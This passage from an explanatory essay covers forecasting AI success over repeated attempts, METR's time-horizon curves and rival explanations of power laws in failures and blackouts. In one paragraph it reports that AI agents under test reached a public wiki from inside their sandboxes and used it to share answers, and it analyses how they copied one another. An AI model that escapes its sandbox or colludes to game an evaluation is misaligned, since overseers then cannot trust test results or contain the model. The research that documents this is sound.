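Several of the same researchers soon found faults in both methods. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the points on the straight-line plot, like those on survival plots of incident sizes, are not independent, and that early points may reflect a term that later becomes negligible. Some of the fitted lines predicted success rates above 100%. The binned estimator instead underestimated success after many attempts, because it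 put too much weight on very hard problems. The paper's replacement method fits a beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and spends more attempts on the hardest problems. It gave the most accurate forecasts on mathematics, programming and harmful requests, for up to 1,000 attempts per problem.

All these methods assume a family of curves, and their results depend heavily on that choice. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that if an evaluator makes $n$ attempts at each problem, the success counts determine the average failure rate for up to $n$ attempts. Beyond $n$, the counts are generally consistent with a range of failure rates, and they don't determine the exponent. Adding more problems makes the counts more precise but does not remove this ambiguity.

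Results from a few attempts per problem may not determine how quickly the failure rate falls over many attempts. Suppose an evaluator makes three attempts at each of a huge number of problems, and equal shares of the problems have zero, one, two and three successes. These counts would result if success rates were spread uniformly from 0 to 100%, or if half the problems had a success rate of 21.1% and the other half 78.9%. After 99 attempts, 1% of problems would remain unsolved in the first case and about three in 100 billion in the second.

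Singh and Singh then measured the ambiguity in four sets of results that Brown and colleagues had published, with 10,000 attempts per problem. They asked what an evaluator with only 16 attempts per problem could conclude about the failure rate after 1,000 attempts, even with unlimited problems of the same kinds. The highest and lowest possible values differed by a factor of 1.5 for one set of programming problems, but by a factor of more than 2,600 for Llama 3 70B on competition mathematics. Increasing the attempts to 64 per problem narrowed the range for that model to about 4%, which adding more problems could not have done.

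The same model's results on 127 grade-school mathematics problems show how a smooth curve can mispredict the failure rate. The model solved each of 126 problems on more than a fifth of its attempts, and the other one on 13 attempts out of 10,000. After 1,000 attempts, nearly all of the expected failure comes from that one problem, so the average failure rate falls exponentially at that problem's rate. A beta distribution fitted to 64 attempts per problem put the failure rate after 1,000 attempts about 200 times too low. Any finite set of solvable problems has a hardest one, and the average failure rate must eventually fall at that problem's rate, so a power law can describe such a set only over a limited range of attempts.

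If some problems are impossible, the average failure rate levels off instead. Llama 3 70B never solved 87 of the 140 programming problems. Even 10,000 attempts can't show whether its success rate on these is zero or one in a million.

### When attempts depend on one another

The argument so far assumes that each attempt at a problem is independent of the others. Bay and Yearick checked this using 500 mathematics problems that a small Llama model had attempted in five separate sessions, 256 times per session. If something about a session made the model better or worse at a problem, its success rate on that problem would vary between sessions by more than chance. Differences between sessions produced a correlation between attempts of only about 0.0007, where 1 would mean that a session's attempts all succeed or all fail together. By comparison, differences in difficulty between problems produced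 correlations of 0.41 to 0.61 in the data from Brown and colleagues. The independence assumption is therefore a good one for fresh attempts with a fixed prompt and fixed settings.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that in ordinary use, earlier responses affect later prompts, and requests can share a user, stored data or a server. Repeated agent runs can also share hidden conditions. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that if the average success rate stays the same, such shared variation can only lower the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts. Suppose a web service is down for half of all sessions, and an agent always succeeds when it is working and never when it is down. Ten attempts in the same session will all fail half the time. Ten independent attempts with the same average success rate would all fail about one time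 in 1,000.

The same mathematics applies to sessions as to problems. If conditions vary enough from session to session, even a single problem could show a power law. An analyst who saw only the pooled curve could not tell whether the variation came from the problems or the conditions.

*UpSkill* (2026) offers a rough correction that replaces $k$ attempts with an effective number, $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between attempts. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 attempts count as about 9. The formula is exact for the precision with which the attempts measure an average success rate, but it can mislead about the chance that they all fail. If hidden conditions spread the success rate uniformly between 0 and 1, the correlation is 1/3 and the effective number never exceeds 3. The formula then implies that the chance of all attempts failing stays above 12.5% however many are made,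 but it actually falls as $1/(k+1)$.

None of these corrections covers attempts in which a model learns from earlier ones. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods in which a model reflects on its mistakes or repairs code after seeing an error message. In those cases $p$ changes from one attempt to the next, so the curve from fresh attempts may not apply to an agent that reads its error messages.

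### Why are there so many nearly impossible problems?

In the mathematics data, the average failure rate followed a power law because it pooled problems of different difficulty, though other processes can produce power laws too. No failure made another more likely, so a power law on its own is not evidence that failures interact, and it doesn't cause the failures. The derivation uses no facts about neural networks and would work equally well for people guessing passwords.

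The exponent depends on both the model and the set of problems, and changing the problems can change the failure rate even if the model stays the same. Doubling a benchmark's size by adding easy problems would halve the failure rate after many attempts but leave the exponent unchanged. Removing every problem with a success rate below one in 1,000 would make the failure rate fall exponentially after a few thousand attempts.

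An exponent of 1 would need little explanation, because any continuous density of success rates with a finite, non-zero value at $p = 0$ produces it. The measured exponents are more surprising because they are well below 1. With an exponent of 0.3, about half of the problems with success rates below one in 1,000 also have rates below one in 10,000, compared with a tenth if success rates were spread uniformly. There must therefore be a reason for the many problems that the model can solve but almost never does.

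Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons for the spread of success rates. Designers choose problems with a range of difficulties, and researchers pay more attention to results that form a striking pattern. Both are plausible, but they test neither, and neither obviously predicts an exponent of 0.3. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) derives a power law from a simplified model of learning. But once that model has learned well enough, the exponent depends only on the distribution of difficulty across individual cases, which the paper assumes.

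Counts can at least show which problems to investigate. For Llama 3 70B on grade-school mathematics, they identify one problem in 127, and someone can then read the failed attempts at that problem to find out what went wrong.

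## Does the fall in success on longer tasks show why AI agents fail?

AI agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, fits a curve to this decline for each model. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the shape of the curves suggests agents fail on long tasks because these have many steps, and failing any one step ruins the whole task. In February 2026 he accepted that a different shape fits better, one that suggests agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. But the curves can't establish that either, because differences in difficulty between tasks would produce the same shape.

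### How METR measures task length

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method. Most of METR's published results are based on a set of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a skilled person from about a second to 30 hours. METR hires professionals to attempt the tasks, times them, and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks, it has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

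Each model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits the curve

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. The number $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50%. The slope $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls around that point. Because $t$ is human time, a horizon of two hours does not mean that the agent works for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

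GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5 about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) presents METR's newest results, from 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that these results include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Ord and the later analysts of the curve's shape used the older tasks.

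The growth of horizons over time is better established than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A forecaster can extend that trend without knowing why agents fail, whereas Ord wanted to use the same data to explain the failures.

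### From a curve to a mechanism

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, borrowed from survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. On METR's tasks, an agent's success rate falls roughly exponentially as tasks get longer.
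2. A constant hazard rate for every minute of human time would produce exactly this kind of fall.
3. The hazard rate would be constant if a task were a long series of subtasks, the agent had to succeed at all of them, and stretches of equal length carried equal and independent risks.
4. So agents probably fail on long tasks because they miss one of many subtasks and do not recover.

With a constant hazard rate $\lambda$, the chance of success is

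$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/h}.$$

The horizon $h$ is then a half-life. An agent with a 1.15% chance of failing in each minute has a horizon of one hour. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work may be unable to do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's part, it has a 25% chance of completing both.

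The model also implies that the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of its 50% horizon, since solving $2^{-t/h} = 0.8$ gives $t = 0.32h$. Ord checked this against METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the 2025 data. Its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon was 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

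The conclusion doesn't follow deductively. Ord reasons from an effect back to a cause that would produce it, and that inference is only as strong as the case against other causes. Ord calls the curve "indirect evidence" for the mechanism, restricts the claim to METR's tasks, and leaves a formal comparison with other curves to later work. Part of the case for the exponential was its simplicity, since it has one adjustable number and METR's curve has two.

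The third premise is also an idealisation. METR chooses tasks that are hard to split into separate pieces, so it would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. A correct early diagnosis makes the later steps easier than a wrong one does, so the steps' risks of failure are not independent.

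Ord noticed that the constant-hazard model did not fit the people who tried METR's tasks. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard, their success rate on 12-hour tasks, which are eight times as long, would be 0.4%, but it was above 20%. (Ord's essay gives the prediction as 6.25%, which makes the gap look smaller than it is.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. Another possible explanation was that the curve pooled people of different ability.

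### Hamilton's reanalysis

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, a standard extension of the constant-hazard model. Its survival function and hazard rate are

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}, \qquad \text{hazard} = \frac{k\ln 2}{h}\left(\frac{t}{h}\right)^{k-1}.$$

The hazard is constant if the shape value $k$ is 1, falls with time if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1, as it does for a machine part that wears out. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every model, and about 0.37 for people.

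Within two weeks Ord had changed position, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that AI agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate. Ord puts $k$ near 0.6 for most of the models and was convinced because it was significantly below 1 for all of them. A better fit alone would not have been persuasive, since a two-parameter curve nearly always fits better than its one-parameter special case.

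The change makes a large difference for tasks much longer or shorter than the horizon. With a $k$ of 0.6, an agent completes 35% of tasks twice as long as its horizon, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. For tasks ten times as long as the horizon, the figures are 6% and 0.1%. The agent completes fewer of the tasks much shorter than its horizon than it would under a constant hazard.

The falling hazard in the fitted curve is a difference between tasks and need not occur during any of them. The curve compares ten-minute tasks with ten-hour tasks, and METR's data do not track progress through a task. Each task has one length, and each attempt ends in a pass or a fail. If the hazard does fall during a task, the obvious explanation is error correction. An agent that has understood the task, fixed its early mistakes and got the first parts working may have less left to go wrong. A lower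 $k$ for people would then mean that people correct errors better.

### The 99% horizon

The Weibull curve is not clearly better than the logistic curve that METR uses. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve fitted better for seven models. In a 2026 analysis of modelling choices for METR, Alexander Barry fitted about a dozen curves and tested how well each predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for all models did best, and the Weibull was about as good as METR's usual logistic curve.

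Curves that are close together for medium-length tasks can be far apart for very short or very long ones. The table shows the chance of success for four curves that all have a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Task length | constant hazard | Weibull, $k$ = 0.6 | Weibull, $k$ = 0.37 | logistic, $\beta$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.9% | 94% | 86% | 98.4% |
| 20 minutes | 79% | 70% | 63% | 75% |
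| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% | 33% |
| 9 hours | 0.2% | 7.5% | 21% | 10% |
| longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.04 seconds | 36 seconds |

For tasks of 20 minutes to nine hours, the Weibull curve with a $k$ of 0.6 and the logistic curve stay within about 5 percentage points of each other, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 12. Ord puts the difference for the real fits at a factor of 20 and concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". With a $k$ of 0.37, the value fitted to people, the 99% horizon is 0.04 seconds, which is too short for anyone even to read a task. The curve therefore can't hold for very short tasks, though it describes people well on tasks of an hour or more.

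A company that wants an agent to work unsupervised cares most about the high-success end of the curve. An agent that fails half the time needs someone to check everything it does, whereas one that fails once in a hundred tasks might not. But high success rates are hard to measure. In 200 attempts at very short tasks, an agent with a 99% success rate fails about twice and one with a 98% rate about four times, a difference that luck can easily produce or hide. If faulty scoring programs wrongly fail the better agent on two more tasks, its measured success rate also drops to about 98%. METR does not report 99% horizons for similar reasons. It would need many more tasks, all very short, and the results would be more sensitive to broken tasks and choices of method.

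The few failures on easy tasks also distort the rest of the curve. When Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted slope shallower, which raises the estimates for tasks hundreds of times longer. The set has no task over 30 hours, so there is little data at the long end to correct this.

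### A falling hazard without any improvement

In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, Frank Proschan (1963) studied a similar puzzle in the air-conditioning systems of a fleet of Boeing 720 jets. In the pooled records, a system became less likely to fail the longer it had run since its last repair. A constant hazard described each aircraft's failures well enough, but the hazard differed between aircraft. Proschan proved that pooling units with different constant hazards always produces a falling hazard.

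The same can happen with tasks. Suppose each task has its own constant hazard $\lambda$, and that these hazards are spread exponentially around an average of one failure per hour, so their density is $e^{-\lambda}$. The average success rate on tasks of length $t$ hours is then

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+t}.$$

This gives 50% at one hour and 10% at nine hours. Agents with a constant hazard and the same one-hour horizon would complete only 0.2% of nine-hour tasks. The pooled hazard is also $1/(1+t)$, so it falls from one per hour at the start to one per ten hours after nine hours. It falls even though each task's hazard is constant, because attempts at high-hazard tasks mostly fail early and the attempts still running are increasingly at safer tasks.

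The curve $1/(1+t)$ is METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1 and a 50% horizon of one hour, as in the last column of the table. Its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so this mixture would produce almost exactly the curve that Ord took as a sign of one constant hazard.

For any $k$ below 1, some spread of constant hazards reproduces the Weibull curve exactly, and the same is true of the logistic curve for any slope up to 1. A curve of either kind would therefore be compatible with agents that correct their mistakes and with agents that never do, however precisely METR measured the average success rate at each length.

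Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. He noted that some tasks are probably easier per minute than others, and that each task could have a constant hazard even if the aggregate does not. The 2026 post presents the falling hazard as something that happens during a task and does not discuss this possibility.

Errors in the recorded task lengths have the same effect as real differences between tasks. Barry estimates that 80% of single timed attempts by people fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that experts' guesses are even less accurate. If half the tasks took three times as long as recorded and the other half a third as long, an agent with a constant hazard and a true horizon of one hour would complete about 5% of the tasks recorded as ten hours long, instead of 0.1%. An analyst who trusted the recorded lengths would see a falling hazard.

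The stability of $k$ across models fits the mixture explanation especially well. According to Ord, $k$ hardly changed as models improved over the years, and Barry got the best predictions by giving all models the same slope. Every model took the same tests, so the slope should be similar across models if it comes mainly from the spread of difficulty in METR's tasks. People have a much lower $k$ on these tests, but their results also pool individuals of different skill, which adds more mixing. The error-correction explanation requires that agents improved greatly at everything except recovering from mistakes. That is possible, and the evidence from $k$ is only suggestive.

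### Data that could separate the explanations

METR has already run some tasks repeatedly, which shows how much tasks differ. It reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, GPT-5 would have succeeded between 40% and 63% of the time on each of these tasks. Six runs would have given the same result every time on only 3% to 7% of them, instead of about two thirds.

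That is more variation than the mixture explanation needs. If each task had a constant hazard, and hazards varied enough between tasks to produce a $k$ of 0.6, six runs would be unanimous on about 35% of tasks at the 50% horizon. The comparison is rough because it uses one model and rounded shares, but it suggests that differences between tasks could account for all of the fall in hazard. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models, where 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if each model's success depended only on task length and runs were independent.

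Repeated runs give only one success rate for each task, so they can't show whether agents also correct their mistakes. To find that out, researchers would need to know when each run went wrong. If an agent completes a one-hour task half the time and the hazard is constant, 29% of runs would fail in the first half hour, and 29% of the remaining runs would fail in the second. If the hazard instead falls as in a Weibull curve with a $k$ of 0.6, the figures would be 37% and 21%. Researchers could distinguish these patterns with a few hundred runs of one task, and because every run would be of the same task, differences between tasks could not explain the result.

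Dating the failures would be difficult, because an agent may make a wrong assumption in its third step that does no visible damage until its three-hundredth. Someone would have to read the logs, decide when the run became unrecoverable, and convert the agent's progress into human time. Reading the logs would also reveal mistakes that the agent made and then repaired, as well as runs that were lost at the start because the agent misread the instructions. These early failures make the hazard fall after the first moments even if the agent never corrects anything.

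Researchers could also vary length and difficulty separately. In METR's tasks the two are hard to disentangle, and difficulty doesn't rise steadily with length. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI models from the results themselves, without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. If the chance of failure were constant for each minute of human time, a model that completes 80% of two-minute tasks should complete about 3.5% of 30-minute tasks, so length can't be the main cause of failure in this range. The flat stretch may just reflect which tasks METR happened to include at each length.

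A cleaner experiment would lengthen tasks by adding more of the same work. For example, an agent could convert 5, 10 or 20 similar files of a program, each of which depends on the one before. If it succeeds 80% of the time with 5 files, a constant hazard implies 64% with 10 and 41% with 20. Since the later files are no easier than the early ones, a slower decline would suggest that the agent learns from the early files or repairs its mistakes. The tasks METR added in November 2026 extend the range of lengths, but some are also more open-ended, and the models did badly on those that required judgement. If the longest tasks are also the most open-ended, lower success on them will not show that length is the cause.

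## Which processes produce power laws, and can the data tell them apart?

METR's success curves could come from agents that correct their mistakes or from agents that never do. Power laws are ambiguous in the same way, because several unrelated processes produce them. One is mixing groups with different failure probabilities, as the results for repeated attempts showed. Four others are exponential growth that stops at a random time, cumulative advantage, self-organised criticality and highly optimised tolerance. These processes suggest different ways to prevent the largest failures, so it matters which one produced the data. The sizes of the failures are rarely enough to identify the process, but other records sometimes make this possible.

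### Growth that stops at a random time

Suppose the harm from a running incident doubles every hour, and responders stop half of all running incidents each hour. After $t$ hours, the harm from an incident that is still running has grown by a factor of $x = 2^t$, and the share of incidents still running is $2^{-t}$, or $1/x$. Harm grows beyond a factor of $x$ only if the incident is still running after $t$ hours, so the survival function is about $1/x$. Roughly one incident in a thousand lasts ten hours and does a thousand times its initial harm.

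More generally, if harm grows as $e^{gt}$ and incidents stop at a constant rate $s$, then

$$S(x) = e^{-s(\ln x)/g} = x^{-s/g}.$$

The tail index is the stopping rate divided by the growth rate, so faster containment raises it.

| Harm each hour | Running incidents stopped each hour | Tail index | Share growing more than 100-fold | More than 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doubles | 75% | 2 | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
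| doubles | 50% | 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| doubles | 29% | 0.5 | 10% | 1% |
| quadruples | 50% | 0.5 | 10% | 1% |

The last two rows have the same tail, so an analyst who knew only the final sizes could not tell slow containment from fast growth.

The harm also has to compound. If a faulty chatbot misleads customers at a steady rate, the harm rises in proportion to time, and incident sizes have an exponential distribution even if the fault usually goes unnoticed for days. If larger incidents attract ever more responders, so that the stopping rate keeps rising, the tail falls faster than any power of $x$.

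Real growth is irregular. Beare and Toda (2020), in *On the emergence of a power law*, give the condition that fixes the tail index $\zeta$ when growth varies:

$$(1-p)\,\mathrm{E}[G^{\zeta}] = 1,$$

where $p$ is the chance of stopping in each period, $G$ is the factor by which the harm grows in a period, and E stands for the average. If $G$ is always 2 and $p$ is one half, $\zeta$ is 1, as before. If $G$ is 1 half the time and 4 the other half, harm still doubles in a typical hour, but $\zeta$ drops to 0.79. Irregular growth therefore makes the tail heavier.

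Beare and Toda tested this process on Covid-19 cases in 2,121 US counties at the end of March 2020. Confirmed cases were growing by about 18% a day, and the rate hardly depended on how many cases a county already had. From the growth rates and the time since each county's first case, they calculated a tail index of 0.936. Their direct estimate from the final case counts was 0.930, with a standard error of 0.081. This match is much better evidence for the process than a good fit would be, because they didn't use the shape of the final distribution to make the prediction. A similar test for AI incidents would need a record of how the harm grew and when someone contained it.

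### Cumulative advantage

In 1925 the statistician Udny Yule proposed a process to explain why a few plant genera contain a great many species. Every species is equally likely to split in two, so a genus with twice as many species gains new ones twice as fast. Occasionally a new species is different enough to found a genus of its own. If $m$ species join existing genera for each new genus, the share $p_k$ of genera with $k$ species settles down to

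$$p_k = \frac{k-1}{k+1+1/m}\;p_{k-1}.$$

For large $k$ the fraction is about $1 - (2+1/m)/k$, which matches the drop from one whole number to the next in a power law with density exponent α = $2 + 1/m$. Flowering plants have about three species per genus, which makes $m$ about 2 and α about 2.5. The measured exponent is also 2.5, but Newman thinks this is probably luck because the model ignores extinction.

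The economist Herbert Simon later applied the idea to cities, and in 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert applied it to links between web pages. In the general version, a page with $k$ links gains new ones in proportion to $k + c$, where the constant $c$ allows pages without links to gain their first. Barabási and Albert's choice of $c$ gives an α of 3, whereas the measured value for the web is about 2.2. A smaller $c$ would give the measured value. But if we can match any exponent above 2 by adjusting $c$, a match is weak evidence that this process produced the data.

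A different process can produce a very similar tail. In June 2026, thousands of AI agents that OpenAI was testing found that a small public wiki accepted edits from inside their sandboxes, and they used it to pass each other answers. A few pages attracted dozens of agents, while most attracted only a handful. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, asked whether agents preferred pages that were already popular or pages they could currently see. Popular pages are usually visible too, but they soon drop off the wiki's list of recent edits if nobody writes on them.

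Among pages with similar numbers of previous authors, agents chose a page with ten entries on the list of recent edits about eight times as often as a page with one. Among pages with similar numbers of entries, they preferred pages with a few previous authors to new ones, but further authors made no difference. The researchers then simulated agents that created a new page 26% of the time and otherwise picked a line at random from the last 100 edits. In the simulation, 2.8% of pages attracted at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1% on the real wiki. Each edit returns a page to the top of the list, so recently edited pages attract more edits even if agents ignore popularity.

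De Marzo and colleagues could see what was visible to the agents, but not what the agents read. The edit log still let the researchers distinguish two explanations that they probably could not have told apart using a simple count of agents per page.

### Self-organised criticality

In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld described a model sandpile. Grains land one at a time on a grid. When a square holds four grains, it topples and passes one to each neighbour, and the neighbours may then topple too. Grains that cross the edge leave the pile. While the pile is low, avalanches are small and few grains leave, so the pile grows. Once it is too high, large avalanches carry sand over the edge. The pile therefore settles near the point where an avalanche can only just keep going.

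A simpler model of the avalanche shows where the power law comes from. Suppose each toppling causes $b$ further topplings on average. If $b$ is less than 1, an avalanche contains $1/(1-b)$ topplings on average, and very large ones are exponentially rare. The average is 10 when $b$ is 0.9 and 100 when $b$ is 0.99. At $b = 1$, avalanches have no typical size, and the survival function falls as $x^{-1/2}$.

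Physicists call this balance a critical point. Most systems reach it only if someone tunes the conditions precisely, so it is an unlikely explanation for power laws in general. The sandpile reaches it on its own, through slow build-up and fast release. The exponent depends on the number of dimensions and the rules for spreading but hardly at all on finer details, a property physicists call universality.

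Newman describes a related model that replaces the sand with a forest. Trees sprout at random on a grid, and lightning burns down every tree connected to the one it strikes. Fire sizes follow a power law with an α of about 1.19, so the tail index is only 0.19.

### Highly optimised tolerance

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle add a forester to the forest model, who knows where sparks tend to land and wants to harvest as much timber as possible. Firebreaks stop fires from spreading, but they use up land. The best plan therefore has small blocks of trees where sparks are common and huge blocks where they are rare. As a result, small fires are frequent, but a spark in an unlikely place destroys a large part of the forest.

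Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, worked out the exponent. Let $p$ be the density of sparks at some place and $s$ the area of the block there. The expected loss to fire, per unit of land, is $ps$. The edge of a block grows only as the square root of its area, so the share of land lost to firebreaks is proportional to $s^{-1/2}$. The forester minimises

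$$ps + c\,s^{-1/2},$$

where $c$ is a constant, and the solution is a block size proportional to $p^{-2/3}$. Where sparks are eight times as rare, the blocks should be four times as large. If the sparks follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the chance that one lands where the density is below $p$ is itself proportional to $p$. Fires larger than $s$ start only in such places, so

$$S(s) \propto p \propto s^{-3/2}.$$

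The tail index is 1.5, although the sparks themselves have a thin-tailed distribution. In $d$ dimensions the index is $1 + 1/d$.

The optimised forest limits damage from the sparks its designer expected but is vulnerable to anything else. A gap in a firebreak lets fire into the neighbouring block. If sparks start to land evenly across the forest, large fires become more common than small ones. A developer who spends most of a testing budget on the most common requests faces a similar trade-off. Whether the remaining failures would follow a power law depends on how much harm each extra hour of testing prevents.

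The power law also requires a forester who cares only about the average harvest. When Newman and colleagues made their forester averse to large losses, the largest blocks shrank and the far tail disappeared. In one simulation, the average harvest fell only from 90.4% of the forest to 88.8%.

### Rival explanations for blackouts

Researchers have used several of these ideas to explain why the number of customers affected by a blackout has a heavy tail. Carreras, David Newman and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*, examined 15 years of North American blackouts. They found power-law tails and moderate correlations over long periods, and the same analysis of a sandpile model gave similar results. They concluded that the data seemed consistent with self-organised criticality.

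*Complex dynamics of blackouts in power transmission systems* (Carreras, Lynch and colleagues, 2004), from the same group, models how a grid could tune itself. Demand grows slowly and pushes power lines towards their limits. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the parts that failed. These opposing pressures could keep the grid near its critical point, where the failure of one line can set off a cascade of almost any size.

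Carlson and Doyle instead used power grids as an example of optimised design. Protective relays and dense connections help a grid survive most disturbances, but they can also turn a small fault into a very large cascade. The engineers' work looks similar in both accounts, but in the sandpile account it is one of the forces holding the grid at a critical point, while in Carlson and Doyle's it creates a special structure that would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

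*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) offers a simpler explanation, that blackout sizes get their tail from city sizes. When failing lines split a grid into islands, at least one island has too little power, and the shortage is proportional to its population. City sizes have a power-law tail, so the largest city dominates that population. In US data, the tail indices for city and blackout sizes are very similar. In simulations where city sizes had no heavy tail, blackout sizes had none either.

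The tail index rules out very little. The simplest critical cascade has an index of 0.5 and therefore an infinite mean. Nesti and colleagues cite studies of the largest blackouts that point to a finite mean, which counts against this cascade but not against critical models with other exponents. Bailey cites an index of 1.5 to 2 for grid failures, which fits optimised design with between one and two dimensions. But the "dimension" of a power grid is not obvious, and if it can be chosen freely, the formula for optimised design can give any index above 1. The formula fails for nuclear accidents, whose index is below 1. Real forest fires have an index of about 0.5, which matches neither the optimised forest nor the one that burns at random.

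Other kinds of evidence are more useful, because the explanations make different predictions about them.

| | Self-organised criticality | Optimised design | City sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations over time | expected, because each blackout changes the state of the grid | none if faults are independent and the design is fixed | none from city sizes alone |
| Effect of upgrades | wears off as demand grows | large if they cover faults the design neglected | fewer large blackouts, same tail index |
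| Course of a large blackout | many small failures in a row | a fault gets past barriers designed for other faults | one or a few splits leave a large city short of power |

Correlations between blackouts favour criticality, though not decisively. In *Initial Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in Electric Power System Blackouts*, Carreras and Newman found that large blackouts tended to be correlated with other large blackouts long afterwards. They measured a Hurst exponent of about 0.7, where 0.5 would mean no long-term correlation. Nesti and colleagues object that similar correlations in two models are an indirect analogy and do not identify a mechanism. Long spells of bad weather or ageing equipment could also produce correlations between blackouts years apart.

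Upgrades to the grid would provide a more direct test. In the model of Nesti and colleagues, strengthening the network reduces the number of large blackouts by a constant factor but leaves the tail index unchanged. They therefore question whether upgrades are the best protection and suggest local generation and storage to help people get through blackouts. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) instead considers maintenance that would suppress large blackouts by moving the grid away from its critical point. Comparing grids before and after such work could help choose between these models, but large blackouts are so rare that this would take many years.

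Researchers can study the course of individual blackouts sooner. In simulations of the German grid, Nesti and colleagues found that 90% of blackouts involved a single split even when the lines were heavily loaded, whereas in a critical cascade many small failures add up. However, the simulated grid had fewer than 600 nodes and didn't produce a power law, so the simulations support their account of how blackouts unfold but not of the tail. Cascades don't guarantee a power law. In the overload model in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020), blackout sizes often fell into two widely separated groups, and the distribution came close to a power law only under particular conditions.

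Carlson and Doyle suggest testing the role of design by rearranging a few parts of the system or replacing specialised parts with more random ones. If the system's behaviour changes radically, design was probably responsible. Engineers can try this in a simulation but not on a power grid that people depend on.

### Power laws as signatures

Researchers still infer criticality from the shape of a distribution's tail. *A Self-Organized Criticality Model of Extreme Events and Cascading Disasters* (Salvaña, Bolingot and Tangonan, 2025) concludes that the US air traffic network is in a self-organised critical state, mainly because the number of disrupted airports follows a power law with an exponent of 2.4. The paper supports the power law with a close straight-line fit on logarithmic axes, which a lognormal can also produce. It also fits power laws to simulated cascades in which half the stress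 drained away at each step and no cascade reached more than 16 airports, so a fitted power law evidently does not require a system on the edge of collapse.

Carlson and Doyle had warned against this inference in their original paper, calling the power law the least important feature of an optimised system. A longer dispute concerned networks. After Barabási and Albert's work, researchers reported power laws in the number of links per node in the web, cells and societies, and many saw these "scale-free" networks as evidence that complex systems organise themselves in a universal way.

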